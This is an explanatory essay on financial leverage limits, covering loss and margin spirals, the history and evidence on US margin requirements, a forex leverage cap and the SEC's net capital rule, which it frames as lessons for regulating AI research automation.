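# Leverage limits in financial regulation and what they can teach about regulating AI research automation

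## Leverage and how it magnifies losses

Leverage limits restrict how much a bank, a fund or a private investor may borrow relative to its own money. They are the most developed example of regulating an amplifier, meaning a mechanism that makes harms from other sources larger or faster. Most rules against harm instead forbid a specific harm. A bank can lose money on mortgages, on government bonds or through a fraud that nobody foresaw, and borrowing makes each of these losses larger relative to its own money. A limit on borrowing therefore gives some protection against all of them, including losses that no regulator has imagined. It also prevents much borrowing that would have done no harm, so the level at which regulators set it matters a lot.

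Some people who work on AI policy put AI research automation in the same class. This is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If it speeds up AI progress in general, it could bring many separate dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for any of them. How much of the financial approach carries over depends on how leverage limits work and where they have failed.

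### Terms and a worked example

Leverage means holding more assets than one's own money would buy, by borrowing or through contracts with the same effect. The owners' own money is equity, which bank regulators usually call capital. It absorbs losses first, before any lender loses anything. Assets divided by equity give the leverage multiple. Bank regulators turn the fraction over: their leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposure, without any adjustment for risk, so a higher ratio means less leverage. (Academic papers, confusingly, often use "leverage ratio" for the multiple.)

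A firm with 100 of assets, 96 of debt and 4 of equity has a multiple of 25. If its assets lose 2% of their value, it still owes 96, so the loss cuts its equity in half, to 2. Its multiple rises to 49, although it has not borrowed any more.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage multiple | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4% |
| After a 2% fall | 98 | 96 | 2 | 49 | about 2% |
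| After selling 48 of assets | 50 | 48 | 2 | 25 | 4% |

If the firm has to get back to 25, its owners can put in new money to pay down debt. The amount needed is fairly small, at 1.92 in this case. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, give it as (λ − 1)/λ for every 1 of loss, where λ is the multiple. Without new money, the firm must sell 48 of assets, nearly half of everything it holds, to repay debt. Many banks sell because selling can be much easier and faster than raising equity, particularly in turbulent markets, according to Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*.

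The sales are so large because selling an asset at its market price doesn't change the firm's equity, and the firm has to shrink its assets to fit the equity it has left. If the price of its assets falls by a fraction x, a firm with equity E and multiple λ must sell E × λ × (λ − 1) × x of them. The required sales therefore grow roughly with the square of the multiple. After the same 2% fall, a firm with the same 4 of equity would have to sell 7.2 at a multiple of 10, compared with 48 at a multiple of 25.

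Lenders describe leverage in terms of margin. Initial margin is the share of a position's value that the investor must put up at the start, 4% in the example. A margin call is a demand for more money or collateral after the position has lost value, and a forced sale is one made to meet such a call or to get back under a limit.

Many bank rules also use risk weights, which count assets judged safer at less than their full value. If a rule counts half of the firm's 100 of assets at full value and the other half at zero, the firm's weighted assets are 50. Its 4 of equity is then 8% of weighted assets, compared with 4% of unweighted assets, so the firm looks twice as strong even though its debts haven't changed.

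### From one loss to many

So far only one firm and its owners have lost anything. The wider damage begins when the firm sells.

Suppose buyers will take the 48 of assets only at a discount, and the market price falls another 1%. The firm loses a further 0.5 on the 50 it has kept. Its equity drops to 1.5, its multiple rises to 33, and it has to sell another 12. Every other holder of the asset has also lost 1% on it. A fund with a multiple of 10 has lost a tenth of its equity because of another firm's margin call. If that fund was already close to its own limit, it now gets a margin call too, and its sales push the price down again.

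Leverage can force investors to sell soon after a price fall because their loans are usually short. Thurner and colleagues describe loans that typically run for about a day, much less time than the borrower expects to need the money. The lender renews the loan daily as long as the debt stays below an agreed fraction of the collateral's value. After a price fall, the lender renews only a smaller loan, and the borrower often sells some of the collateral to repay the difference. This can make investors sell just when they think the asset is cheapest.

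*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, published by Brunnermeier and Pedersen in December 2008, distinguishes market liquidity, the ease of trading an asset, from funding liquidity, the ease with which traders can obtain money. In their model, professional traders smooth out temporary gaps between buyers and sellers, using loans from financiers who set the margins. The loss spiral just described, in which falling prices cause losses and losses cause sales, can be accompanied by a margin spiral. Financiers who cannot tell whether a price has fallen because of real news or only because buyers are scarce expect more volatility and raise the margin. In October 1987 the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. After such a rise, a trader with no spare cash would have had to close two thirds of the position, even without having lost anything on it.

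The two spirals reinforce each other, so their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The model also has tipping points, where a small loss to traders makes market liquidity drop abruptly. Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate the amplification by comparing the subprime mortgage losses of 2007–2008, several hundred billion dollars, with stock market losses of more than $8 trillion. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the spirals caused, because share prices also fell on the prospect of a recession. Margins can also steady the market. When financiers know that a price drop is temporary, the low price gives them a cushion against losses, so they can lower margins.

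The economist John Geanakoplos sees these crises as the end of a longer cycle. *The Leverage Cycle* (Geanakoplos, 2009) argues that supply and demand set leverage as well as the interest rate on a loan, which is all they set in standard theory, and that swings in leverage move asset prices. When lenders ask for little money down, the most optimistic buyers can buy more and bid prices up. They are also the most indebted, so a downturn hits them hardest, and the assets pass to people who value them less. Thurner and colleagues report that leverage on the safest-rated mortgage securities reached 60 to 1 in 2006. After the crisis broke, US securities dealers halved their leverage within a single quarter, according to *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, and it does not separate the effect of deleveraging on prices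 from the reverse effect.

### Why the borrower's own caution is not enough

Leverage would not call for public rules if borrowers and lenders bore all of its costs. They bear part of these costs. If the assets in the example fall by 10%, the owners lose their 4 and the lenders lose 6. Lenders who anticipate such losses can charge more interest or ask for more margin.

The loan contract doesn't account for harm to anyone besides the borrower and the lender. When the firm sells 48 of assets into a weak market, other holders of those assets lose money, some of them fail, and their employees and customers suffer in turn. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain an externality. A borrower choosing between a leverage multiple of 10 and one of 25 has no reason to count this cost, and neither does the lender, so both tend to accept more leverage than they would if they bore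 it themselves.

Competition makes restraint even harder. Thurner and colleagues ran simulations in which nine funds could hold assets worth at most three times their own wealth, while the limit for a tenth varied from one to ten. With a limit above three, the tenth fund earned higher returns and attracted more capital. In a real market, its rivals would be under pressure to borrow more too. Crashes hit the most aggressive funds hardest, but only after average leverage in the market had gradually risen, and leverage then began to rise again. A manager who understands this and borrows less will lose clients during what may be many good years.

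This is a case for a limit that binds everybody, but it gives little guidance on where to set the limit. Most people buy homes on credit and companies use it to do business, so the target is not zero leverage. Aymanns and colleagues therefore judge a policy by how much leverage it permits for a given amount of risk to the whole system.

### When the limit itself forces the sale

Regulators adopt leverage limits partly to prevent these spirals. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the international standards for banks, states in *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* that the leverage ratio is meant to restrict the build-up of leverage and so avoid "destabilising deleveraging processes". But the BIS standard also requires banks to meet its 3% minimum "at all times", including during a crash. The firm in the worked example sold because it had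 to get back to a multiple of 25; otherwise it might have stayed at 49 and waited for prices to recover.

The simulation by Thurner and colleagues isolates this effect. It contains one asset with a constant underlying value, which noise traders buy and sell nearly at random. Ten funds buy the asset when its price drops below the underlying value, and buy more as the price falls further. They can borrow from a bank to do this, up to a maximum leverage ratio. Investors shift their money towards funds with good recent returns. All the random shocks follow a normal distribution, in which very large moves almost never happen.

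Without borrowing, price changes stayed close to a normal distribution, and the funds made prices slightly less volatile. With a maximum leverage multiple of 10, large falls became far more common than under a normal distribution, a pattern called fat tails. The tails grew heavier as the permitted leverage rose to a multiple of about 10, and they matched those of US shares at about 7.5.

This happens because a fund below its leverage limit buys when the price falls, which supports the price, but a fund at the limit has to sell. All the largest falls came when at least one fund was at its limit, and the random shocks that set off the crashes were of ordinary size.

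Banks often lower the leverage they allow when markets have been volatile and raise it when markets have been calm, which is sensible for one bank lending to one fund. When every lender in the simulation did this, more funds defaulted than under a fixed limit, at least for maximum multiples between 7 and 15. This happened even though the moving limit was never looser than the fixed one, because it tightened for all funds at once and so caused the sales it was meant to prevent.

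The three economists point out that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold when prices fell and the bank kept the assets of bankrupt funds instead of selling them. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), a more recent simulation, reproduces the fat tails, but only where traders are weakly anchored to an underlying value. Thurner and colleagues had also attributed volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent days to come in runs, to leverage, but it hardly changed with leverage in the newer model.

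Aymanns and Farmer built a model in which banks are the main actors. Their bank uses value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it could lose with a given small probability, and keeps that estimate no larger than its equity. Its target leverage is then a constant divided by the volatility it has recently measured, so when measured volatility halves, the target doubles. The main simulation has one such bank, three stocks and a noise trader. Prices and leverage repeatedly rose slowly and then collapsed suddenly, with no large outside shock. The bank's measured risk was at its lowest just before each crash. When the modellers let the bank's leverage drift instead of having the bank manage it, prices moved much less.

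They then tried several remedies in a simplified version of the model:

- A fixed cap on leverage damped the cycle if it was low enough. A cap above the level the bank would have chosen anyway did nothing.
- Letting leverage rise with volatility, the reverse of normal practice, made the system stable over a wider range, though there was always some level of leverage at which it broke down.
- A regulator who loosened the limit after price falls and tightened it after rises could cut price swings by a factor of about ten, but one who reacted too strongly lost most of the benefit.

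In the follow-up by Aymanns and colleagues, tightening in volatile times worked best when banks were small, leverage was low and most shocks came from outside. A nearly constant multiple did better when banks were large or leverage was high. The risk to the system also fell greatly when banks moved back to their target more slowly, which suggests that the time a firm has to comply can matter as much as the limit.

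These models are too crude to determine what a legal limit should be. But they suggest that a low fixed limit is safer than a high one, and that a limit that tightens for everyone when prices fall can be worse than a looser fixed one.

### Four kinds of rule

People use "leverage limit" for at least four different instruments.

A cap on borrowing limits how much debt a borrower may take on or how much a lender may lend against an asset. The United States has capped borrowing to buy shares since 1934, in response to the crash of 1929. If a cap applies only when the loan is made, a later fall in the asset's price need not force anyone to sell.

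A minimum capital requirement works from the other side of the balance sheet, setting how much of its own capital a firm must hold at all times. The 3% leverage ratio in the BIS standard lets a bank's exposure reach about 33 times its capital. For a simple firm, this is mathematically the same as capping the ratio of exposure to capital. For a real bank, the effect depends heavily on what counts as capital and exposure, since contracts can create exposure without any loan.

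A collateral requirement protects one party to a trade by making the other hand over cash or securities, as futures margins did in 1987. The amount required usually depends on market conditions, so it tends to rise in a crisis, when cash is scarcest.

The remaining instrument is a buffer. The regulator specifies a shock, such as a 2% fall in asset prices, and requires enough resources above the minimum to absorb it. In the worked example, a firm with 100 of assets that wants to stay within a multiple of 25 after such a fall needs to start with 5.92 of equity instead of 4. The fall then leaves it with 98 of assets and 3.92 of equity, a multiple of exactly 25, so it doesn't have to sell anything. The extra 1.92 is what the owners of a firm that started with 4 would have had to raise during the fall. The buffer prevents a forced sale only if the firm is allowed to use it. If the regulator treats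 5.92% as the new minimum and demands it again the next morning, the firm will be forced to sell after all.

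## US margin requirements on shares since 1934

The American cap on borrowing to buy shares is the oldest of these four instruments still in use at a national level, and economists have an unusually long record to study. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed the cap 22 times in the first forty years and has not changed it since. The cap seems to have reduced the kind of borrowing it covers. Economists still disagree about whether it ever made share prices steadier, which was much of its purpose.

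### What Congress wanted

Before the crash of 1929, brokers decided for themselves how much to lend. *Margin Requirements, Margin Loans, and Margin Rates* (Fortune, 2000) reports that they would lend as much as 90% of the price of a share, which left the customer with a margin of 10% and a leverage multiple of 10. Many people blamed this credit for both the boom and the depth of the fall. In 1933 the New York Stock Exchange told its member firms to lend customers no more than half the value of the customers' holdings. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then gave the Federal Reserve Board power over the terms of such loans.

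According to *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity* (Kupiec, 1997), Congress wanted margin requirements to reduce "excessive" credit in securities trading, protect investors from borrowing too much, and make share prices less volatile. The concern about credit came from a belief that the economy had a fixed pool of it, so a dollar lent to a speculator could not also finance a factory. Few economists now think that controls on one type of loan are an efficient way to manage credit.

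The idea that margin requirements would steady share prices relied on a theory called pyramiding. When shares bought with borrowed money rise in price, the investor's equity rises too. The investor can then borrow against that equity to buy more shares, which pushes the price up further. When the price starts to fall, forced sales push it below what the shares are worth, much as in the leverage cycle that Geanakoplos later described.

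### A formula that tightened as prices rose

Section 7 of the Act, now the *Margin requirements* section of the U.S. Code, gave the Board a starting formula. A lender could advance the higher of 55% of the share's current price or its lowest price in the past 36 months, but no more than 75% of the current price. The required margin therefore ranged from 25% to 45%.

Suppose a share's lowest price in the past three years is $50, and the price doubles from there.

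| Current price | 55% of price | 36-month low, up to 75% of price | Largest loan | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $27.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 | 25% |
| $60 | $33.00 | $45.00 | $45.00 | 25% |
| $70 | $38.50 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 29% |
| $80 | $44.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 38% |
| $90 | $49.50 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 44% |
| $100 | $55.00 | $50.00 | $55.00 | 45% |

Between about $67 and $91, the largest permitted loan stays at $50, so a buyer has to pay all of any further price rise in cash. Time magazine called this range the "anti-pyramid zone" in 1936. Above $91, the permitted loan grows with the price again, at the lower rate of 55 cents per dollar.

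This made pyramiding much harder. An investor who bought one share at $50 with $12.50 in cash and a $37.50 loan has $62.50 of equity when the price reaches $100. If the required margin had stayed at 25%, that equity would have supported $250 of shares, and the investor could have bought another $150 worth without adding cash. At 45% it supports about $139, so the investor can buy only about $39 more.

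The formula also loosened when prices fell. If the share dropped from $100 to $70, the margin on a new purchase would fall from 45% to 29%, making it easier to buy while others were selling. In the model by Aymanns and Farmer, a regulator who loosened after falls and tightened after rises could make prices much steadier. The 1934 formula did this without any official having to judge whether prices were too high. But it used the lowest price from only the previous three years. If the share stayed at $100 for that long, $100 would become the new low and lenders could again lend 75% of the price.

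The Board used the formula for 18 months from October 1934 in Regulation T, its rule for brokers. According to the Board's press statement, reprinted in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 1424* (1934), brokers could lend up to 75% of the value of many securities, and less on those that had risen fast since July 1933, the date from which the Act initially measured a security's lowest price. In February 1936 the Board cut the lowest loan limit from 55% to 45%. On 1 April it abolished the link to past prices, so brokers could then lend up to 45% on any listed share.

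By then the formula had almost no effect. The Federal Reserve Board noted when announcing *Regulation U* (1936) that the 45% figure already applied to three quarters of trading. A share reached that figure only when its price was more than 2.2 times its low, so most trading was in shares that had risen past the point where the formula stopped tightening. The formula remains in the statute, but the Act also lets the Board set margins above or below it.

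### Twenty-two changes and a freeze

After April 1936 the requirement was a single percentage that the Federal Reserve Board changed at its discretion. The Federal Reserve's list of every level shows a cut from 55% to 40% in November 1937, and the requirement has never been lower since the Board dropped the formula. In January 1946 the Board raised it to 100%, which for about a year prohibited borrowing from brokers or banks to buy the shares covered. In 1958 it went from 70% to 50% in January, back to 70% in August and up to 90% in October. The last change, from 65% to 50%, took effect on 3 January 1974, so an investor can now start with a leverage multiple of 2.

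Twelve of the changes were increases and ten were cuts, with an average size of 18 percentage points. The Federal Reserve Board most often cited excess speculation as its reason for raising the requirement (Akbas, Ay and Koch, 2023, *Initial Margin Requirements and Market Efficiency*). In 1937 the Board cut the requirement more than ten weeks into a market collapse, after brokers and bankers had demanded it. Time reported that the Board gave no explanation. William McChesney Martin, the Board's chairman, told the Senate in 1955 that preventing excessive credit reduced the dangers of pyramiding and forced sales.

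A 1984 study by the Board's staff concluded that margin requirements did not work as a control on credit, were the wrong tool for protecting investors and probably could not control volatility. The Board has kept the requirement at 50% since 1974. The economist Robert Shiller urged it to start adjusting the requirement again in 2000, when technology shares were soaring. The Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, again faced the question of whether to adjust it in early 2021, during the frenzy over shares in the retailer GameStop.

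The requirement applies only when an investor buys. This surprised Wall Street in 1936, although the Board insisted that the rule had always worked this way. If the share price later falls, Regulation T does not require the investor to sell, but it restricts what they may do in the account. Time reported that about a third of members' margin accounts were restricted in this way when the Exchange surveyed them in 1936.

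Exchanges and brokers set a separate requirement, the maintenance margin, which determines when an investor gets a margin call. In Fortune's example, an investor buys 1,000 shares at $100, borrowing $50,000 from a broker that requires a maintenance margin of 25%. The investor gets a call if the price falls by more than a third, to below $66.67. At $65, the account is $1,250 short. If the investor has no cash to add, the broker has to sell $5,000 of shares, because at a 25% margin each dollar of shortfall takes four dollars of sales to correct.

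The gap between the initial and the maintenance margin is therefore a buffer that the investor may use up. If the initial margin were 75%, the price could fall by two thirds before a margin call, but if it were 25%, any fall would trigger one. Fortune describes the initial requirement as a mild automatic stabiliser that restricts debt more in rising markets than in falling ones, but considers the chance that it could prevent a boom or a crash "extremely remote".

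### Ways around the cap

Investors began to avoid the requirement almost as soon as it existed. It covered brokers but not banks until Regulation U closed that gap in May 1936, so a customer limited to a 45% loan from a broker could perhaps get 75% from a bank. Brokers also gave customers a few days to put up their margin, and some buyers sold within three or four days without putting up any. The Federal Reserve (1936) asked its regional banks that year for their views on an amendment to stop this. It extended the rules to other domestic lenders in 1968 and to Americans borrowing abroad in 1971.

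Other ways around the limits were harder to block. The Board tried to limit only loans for buying shares, so an investor could mortgage a house, spend the money on shares and have the same leverage as before. *Margin Lending and Stock Market Volatility* (Fortune, 2001) lists several such substitutes. Borrowing by companies can also replace margin loans. If tighter margins discourage investors from borrowing, interest rates may fall, and companies may then borrow more. This makes their shares riskier and gives shareholders leverage that does not appear in any margin account.

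Futures and options made substitution much easier. Options on individual shares began trading on an exchange in 1973, and futures on share indexes followed in the early 1980s. A buyer of an index future gets the gains and losses on a basket of shares without buying the shares, and puts up only enough to cover about a day's possible loss, far less than 50% of the shares' value. Total return swaps, which Archegos used decades later, had a similar effect through private contracts with banks.

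If investors replace margin loans with other debt, margin requirements fail to protect them but might still help steady prices. Fortune points out that a broker can call in a margin loan at any time, while a home loan usually runs for a fixed term. If a higher requirement moves investors from margin loans to home loans, their total debt stays the same but fewer of them have to sell in a crash. A move to futures is less likely to help, because holders of futures face daily margin calls.

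### The reports on the 1987 crash

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. Several official bodies investigated the crash and disagreed about how large a part leverage played in it.

The New York Stock Exchange's Katzenbach report described margin rules as an effective way to control speculation and steady the market. It attributed volatility in shares to low margins on index futures and recommended raising those margins. The Exchange had a commercial interest in this recommendation because index futures traded on rival exchanges in Chicago. Kupiec notes that the report contradicted the Fed's 1984 study without offering evidence. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, largely agreed with the Exchange.

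The presidential commission under Nicholas Brady wanted margins to be consistent across markets but did not specify a level. A working group of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, thought existing margins were adequate to protect against default. David Ruder of the SEC believed that higher futures margins would reduce volatility, but Alan Greenspan of the Fed and the other two members did not think the evidence supported this. They worried that higher margins would leave fewer traders willing to buy and sell.

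In 1992 Congress gave the Fed authority over margins on share index futures, and the Fed passed it to the CFTC the following year. The United States therefore still has two margin systems, one to restrict credit for buying shares and one to make sure that futures traders can pay.

### Less credit, but calmer prices?

An effect on credit is easier to show. Kupiec's survey of the research reports that increases in the requirement seem to have reduced margin lending, and that higher margins in futures markets reduced the number of open contracts. Akbas and colleagues also treat the requirement as having constrained investors' borrowing between 1934 and 1974. These findings don't show how much total borrowing fell, because margin debt excludes mortgages and other substitutes.

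The most prominent evidence that higher margin requirements reduce volatility is a 1988 study by Gikas Hardouvelis. He compared the margin requirement with the volatility of monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1934 to 1987. He estimated that raising the requirement by 10 percentage points would lower volatility by 8% in the following month, and by more in the long run. For small companies, the long-run reduction was about 15%. These effects are large, given that the Board often changed the requirement by 20 points or more.

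David Hsieh and Merton Miller argued in 1990 that the result came from the way Hardouvelis had built his data. He measured each month's volatility over the previous 12 months, so neighbouring observations shared 11 months of returns. He also averaged the margin requirement over 12 months, which made both series move slowly, and slow-moving series can easily appear related when they are not. After Hsieh and Miller corrected for this, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

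They also objected to a version of the analysis that held the amount of margin credit constant. According to the pyramiding theory, a higher requirement steadies prices by reducing margin credit, so holding credit constant removes the effect the study was supposed to measure. Hardouvelis published an expanded study in 1990 with a different measure of volatility, adapted from one by William Schwert, but Hsieh and Miller found that his changes to Schwert's measure produced far too many extreme values.

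Tests by Schwert and several other economists found no sign that higher margin requirements lowered volatility. Volatility tended to rise before the Board raised the requirement. Kupiec concludes that no substantial body of evidence shows that regulators can manage volatility through margins. He was not a neutral judge, since he had published one of the critical studies, but the other critics reached the same result with different methods.

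Hardouvelis returned to the question with Pericli and Theodossiou in *The Asymmetric Relation Between Margin Requirements and Stock Market Volatility*, using daily, weekly and monthly returns from October 1934 to September 1994 and a model in which volatility changes over time. Higher margins were followed by lower volatility, and the relationship was much stronger in rising markets than in falling ones. They recommended raising the requirement during unwarranted price increases and lowering it immediately after large declines, which is roughly what the 1934 formula had done. Their longer sample adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the requirement did not change during the last twenty years of the sample.

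None of these studies could compare affected shares with similar unaffected ones, because the Board changed the margin requirement for the whole market at once, and did so in response to what the market was doing. Some economists instead studied shares traded outside the exchanges, where investors could buy on margin only the shares on a list kept by the Fed. If borrowing makes prices unstable, a share should become more volatile when it joins the list. Paul Seguin found in 1990 that volatility fell by about 2% on average, while trading rose by about 30%. Investors may also have seen joining the list as an endorsement by the Fed, so Seguin's result does not isolate the effect of borrowing.

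Seguin and Gregg Jarrell made a similar comparison for October 1987, when margin debt was at a record. The increase in trading was 14% to 40% higher for shares that investors could buy on margin, probably in part because of forced sales. But these shares lost 0.8 percentage points less than the others. This counts against the pyramiding theory but does not refute it. An investor facing a margin call can sell whatever is easiest to sell, and a fall in one group of shares frightens the holders of another. If forced sales pulled down the whole market, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

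### Evidence from futures and options

If leverage makes share prices volatile, they should have become more volatile when futures and options arrived. Kupiec reviews many tests of this prediction, and most suggest it is wrong. Douglas Skinner studied 304 cases between 1973 and 1986 in which an exchange introduced options on a company's shares. The shares' volatility fell by 17% on average, and the typical fall was about 10% after adjusting for the market as a whole. Lawrence Harris found that shares in the S&P 500 became more volatile than comparable shares after index futures arrived, but the difference was at most 0.14 percentage points, compared with normal daily volatility of about 2%.

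Changes in futures margins have no visible calming effect either. Exchanges raise margins after volatility goes up, and several studies found that volatility did not respond. One of them, a 1995 study of metals futures by Hardouvelis himself and Dongcheol Kim, found that higher margins reduced the number of contracts outstanding but left prices as volatile as before.

The crash of October 1987 makes this evidence harder to interpret. Avraham Kamara, Thomas Miller and Andrew Siegel compared the S&P 500 before and after the introduction of index futures, adjusting for economic conditions. The remaining volatility was significantly lower in the futures period if they left out October 1987, but the variance was almost twice as high if they included it. Whether to count that month depends on whether futures helped cause the crash, which the comparison was meant to find out.

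The theory is mainly about crashes. In the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, leverage had its largest effect through rare, very large price falls that happened when funds reached their leverage limits. Most of the margin studies measure ordinary monthly or daily volatility, so they could miss the effect of a policy that prevented one crash in thirty years but left normal months unchanged. No study of a single market over a few decades could measure such an effect well.

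There are also reasons to expect a small effect. In Fortune's data for 1985 to early 2000, margin debt was usually between 1% and 1.5% of the value of US shares. In the spring of 2000, customers with margin accounts were using only a little over 40% of the debt they were allowed, up from 15% in 1985. A cap doesn't directly affect someone who wants to borrow less than it allows.

Fortune's 2001 study looked at margin debt itself, using returns from 1975 to 2001, when the margin requirement did not change. More margin debt was associated with larger price increases after three months of rising prices, and with larger falls after three months of falling prices. This fits the pyramiding theory, but the effect was small. Cutting margin debt from 1.25% to 1% of the market's value, which would be a large reduction, was associated with a fall in the NASDAQ index's monthly volatility from 6.42% to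 6.30% at most. The effect on the S&P 500 was negligible. Fortune cautions that margin debt may only indicate later volatility, not cause it.

The direction of the effect is also unclear in theory. Kupiec and Steve Sharpe built a model in which a higher margin requirement can make prices more or less volatile. It steadies prices if it restrains over-optimistic buyers in a boom, but it deepens a fall if it stops investors who are willing to take risks from buying after prices have dropped.

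### What the requirement did to markets

Two more recent studies of the 22 changes examined different questions, and both found effects. Jylhä (2018), in *Margin Requirements and the Security Market Line*, examined how average returns vary with beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. In standard theory, shares with a higher beta should earn more on average, to compensate investors for the risk. Jylhä found that average returns rose less with beta when margin requirements were tighter.

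A likely reason is that investors who want more risk can either borrow to buy ordinary shares or buy riskier shares with their own money. When the Fed restricted borrowing, some of them apparently bought riskier shares, which raised their prices and lowered their later returns. A regulator who watched only margin debt would therefore have overestimated how much the limit reduced risk.

Akbas and colleagues studied how quickly share prices adjust to news. They collected 79,062 earnings announcements from 1934 to 1975, most of them by hand from issues of the *Wall Street Journal*. For each quarter, they compared companies with surprisingly good earnings to companies with surprisingly bad earnings. The gap between the two groups' share prices opens partly at once and partly over the following months, whereas in an efficient market it should all open at once.

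When the requirement was below 55%, the good-news shares outperformed the bad-news shares by 3.70% in the first two days and by another 3.48% over the next 60 trading days. When it was above 75%, the corresponding figures were 3.17% and 5.37%. About half of the adjustment came in the first two days when margins were low, compared with less than two fifths when they were high. The three economists conclude that high margins held back well-informed traders more than they did speculators trading on hunches.

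The Board may instead have raised the requirement when speculation was widespread, and the speculation may have made the market slow. The researchers checked announcements just before each increase, when speculation should already have been high, and found no unusual delay. Trading after surprising news was also weaker under high margins, which fits a shortage of borrowed money better than excess speculation. The requirement was above 75% in only three periods, totalling less than five years. The main regressions use all the levels and control for many other conditions, but the evidence comes from few separate episodes.

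The harm they identify is probably modest, but a higher requirement causes it even if it never leads to a forced sale. The Board could limit borrowing in general but had no way to target only the borrowing that made prices worse.

### A cap with a control group

A better test came from the currency market. In October 2010 the CFTC capped the leverage that US brokers could offer to private individuals trading currencies, at 50 to 1 for the major currencies and 20 to 1 for others. European traders did not face this rule, so Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek used them as a control group in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (2019). They compared how each group's trading changed when the US cap came in, which removes the effect of anything that happened to currency markets in general.

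The cap reduced US traders' volume by 23%. Losses fell by 40% among traders who had used high leverage. Brokers' operating capital fell by 25%, which suggests that customers' losses had been an important source of their income. The gap between brokers' buying and selling prices did not widen relative to the control group, so the cap did not make trading more expensive for those who remained.

This is good evidence that leverage limits can protect investors, an aim the Fed's staff had dismissed in the case of shares. Private traders are probably too small a part of the currency market for us to learn much about volatility from the study. The cap of 50 to 1 is also much looser than the limit on shares. It still allows an investor to lose everything on a 2% move, so the benefits came from removing only the most extreme leverage.

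### Margin debt and day trading in 2026

The Fed's 50% requirement is still in force, and margin debt has grown rapidly. It was $1.06 trillion in August 2025, according to *Margin Statistics* from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A year later, Wong and Mulvey's *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* (2026) reported that the debt had passed $1.5 trillion, up 50% in a year. In September 2026 it was $1.48 trillion, slightly below its June peak, and annual growth had slowed to 31.4%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026).

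Record margin debt in dollars does not by itself mean that investors have become more leveraged, because the value of their shares may have risen too. Fortune found that margin debt tended to be low relative to share values when prices were high. Margin debt also includes some borrowing unrelated to buying shares, such as cash that customers withdraw from their accounts.

Regulators have replaced the rules for day traders, who buy and sell within a day. Regulation T applies to the positions in an account at the end of the day, so it requires no initial margin from someone who has closed them all by then. To cover these traders, FINRA's old rules required at least $25,000 of equity from a "pattern day trader", which FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves FINRA "Intraday Margin Standards"* describes as a customer who makes four or more day trades within five business days.

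On 4 June 2026, FINRA (2026) replaced the $25,000 minimum with a requirement that depends on what the customer holds. Brokers must work out the largest amount by which an account's equity falls below its required maintenance margin during the day, and have the customer cover this shortfall as promptly as possible. A customer who habitually pays late and leaves a shortfall uncovered for five business days can't take on new debt or short positions for 90 days or until they cover it. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to make the change.

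The new rule tracks exposure more closely than a fixed minimum did, and it lets people with small accounts trade more freely. But it does not require brokers to monitor accounts in real time. They may calculate the shortfall once, at the end of the day, and count money that arrived in the afternoon as if it had been there in the morning. A customer can therefore be short of margin for several hours without the broker's calculation showing it.

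## The SEC's 2004 net capital rule for investment banks

Margin requirements limit how much a broker's customers may borrow. The brokers themselves are subject to the SEC's net capital rule, which was changed for the largest firms in 2004. By the end of September 2008, none of the five big independent US investment banks was left. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies. No leverage limit of about 12 to 1 applied to these firms in 2004, although many people blamed the SEC for abolishing one. The SEC did loosen the rule, but in a way that most accounts left out.

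### What the rule measured

The rule applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. In an investment bank the broker-dealer was a subsidiary, and the rule did not cover the parent company or its other businesses. The rule is meant to ensure that a failing broker-dealer can pay its customers and close in an orderly way. Broker-dealers must therefore hold more than a dollar of highly liquid assets for each dollar they owe, according to the Mercatus Center's *US Broker-Dealer Regulation*.

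The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how firms calculate net capital in *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009). A firm starts with its assets minus its liabilities and adds back certain loans that rank behind its other debts. It then subtracts whatever it cannot quickly turn into cash, such as buildings and unsecured claims. Finally, it subtracts a "haircut" from the securities it owns, a fixed percentage of their value that depends on how risky and how hard to sell they are. Securities with no ready market count for nothing.

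Haircuts restrain leverage indirectly. If a firm borrows $100 to buy shares, its net worth stays the same, but a 15% haircut reduces its net capital by $15. A firm with $1 billion of net capital to spare could buy at most $6.7 billion of such shares. It could buy up to $100 billion of safer securities with a 1% haircut.

The firm compares its net capital with a required minimum, which it can choose to set by either of two tests. The basic test limits most of the firm's debts to 15 times its net capital. The firm has to alert regulators at 12 times, which is probably where the 12 in the popular story comes from. The alternative test does not depend on the firm's total debt and requires net capital of at least $250,000 or 2% of what customers owe the firm, whichever is greater. Most broker-dealers that held customer accounts, including the largest, used the alternative test, so the 15-to-1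 limit did not apply to them. The GAO states that the five investment banks and their broker-dealers had no explicit leverage limit, other than risk-based ones, before or after 2004.

### The bargain of 2004

The large firms had wanted the net capital rule changed for years. Henry Paulson, then head of Goldman Sachs, urged the SEC to change it in 2000, according to the blog This Modern World. The firms already used mathematical models to manage their risks and wanted to use them to calculate their capital as well.

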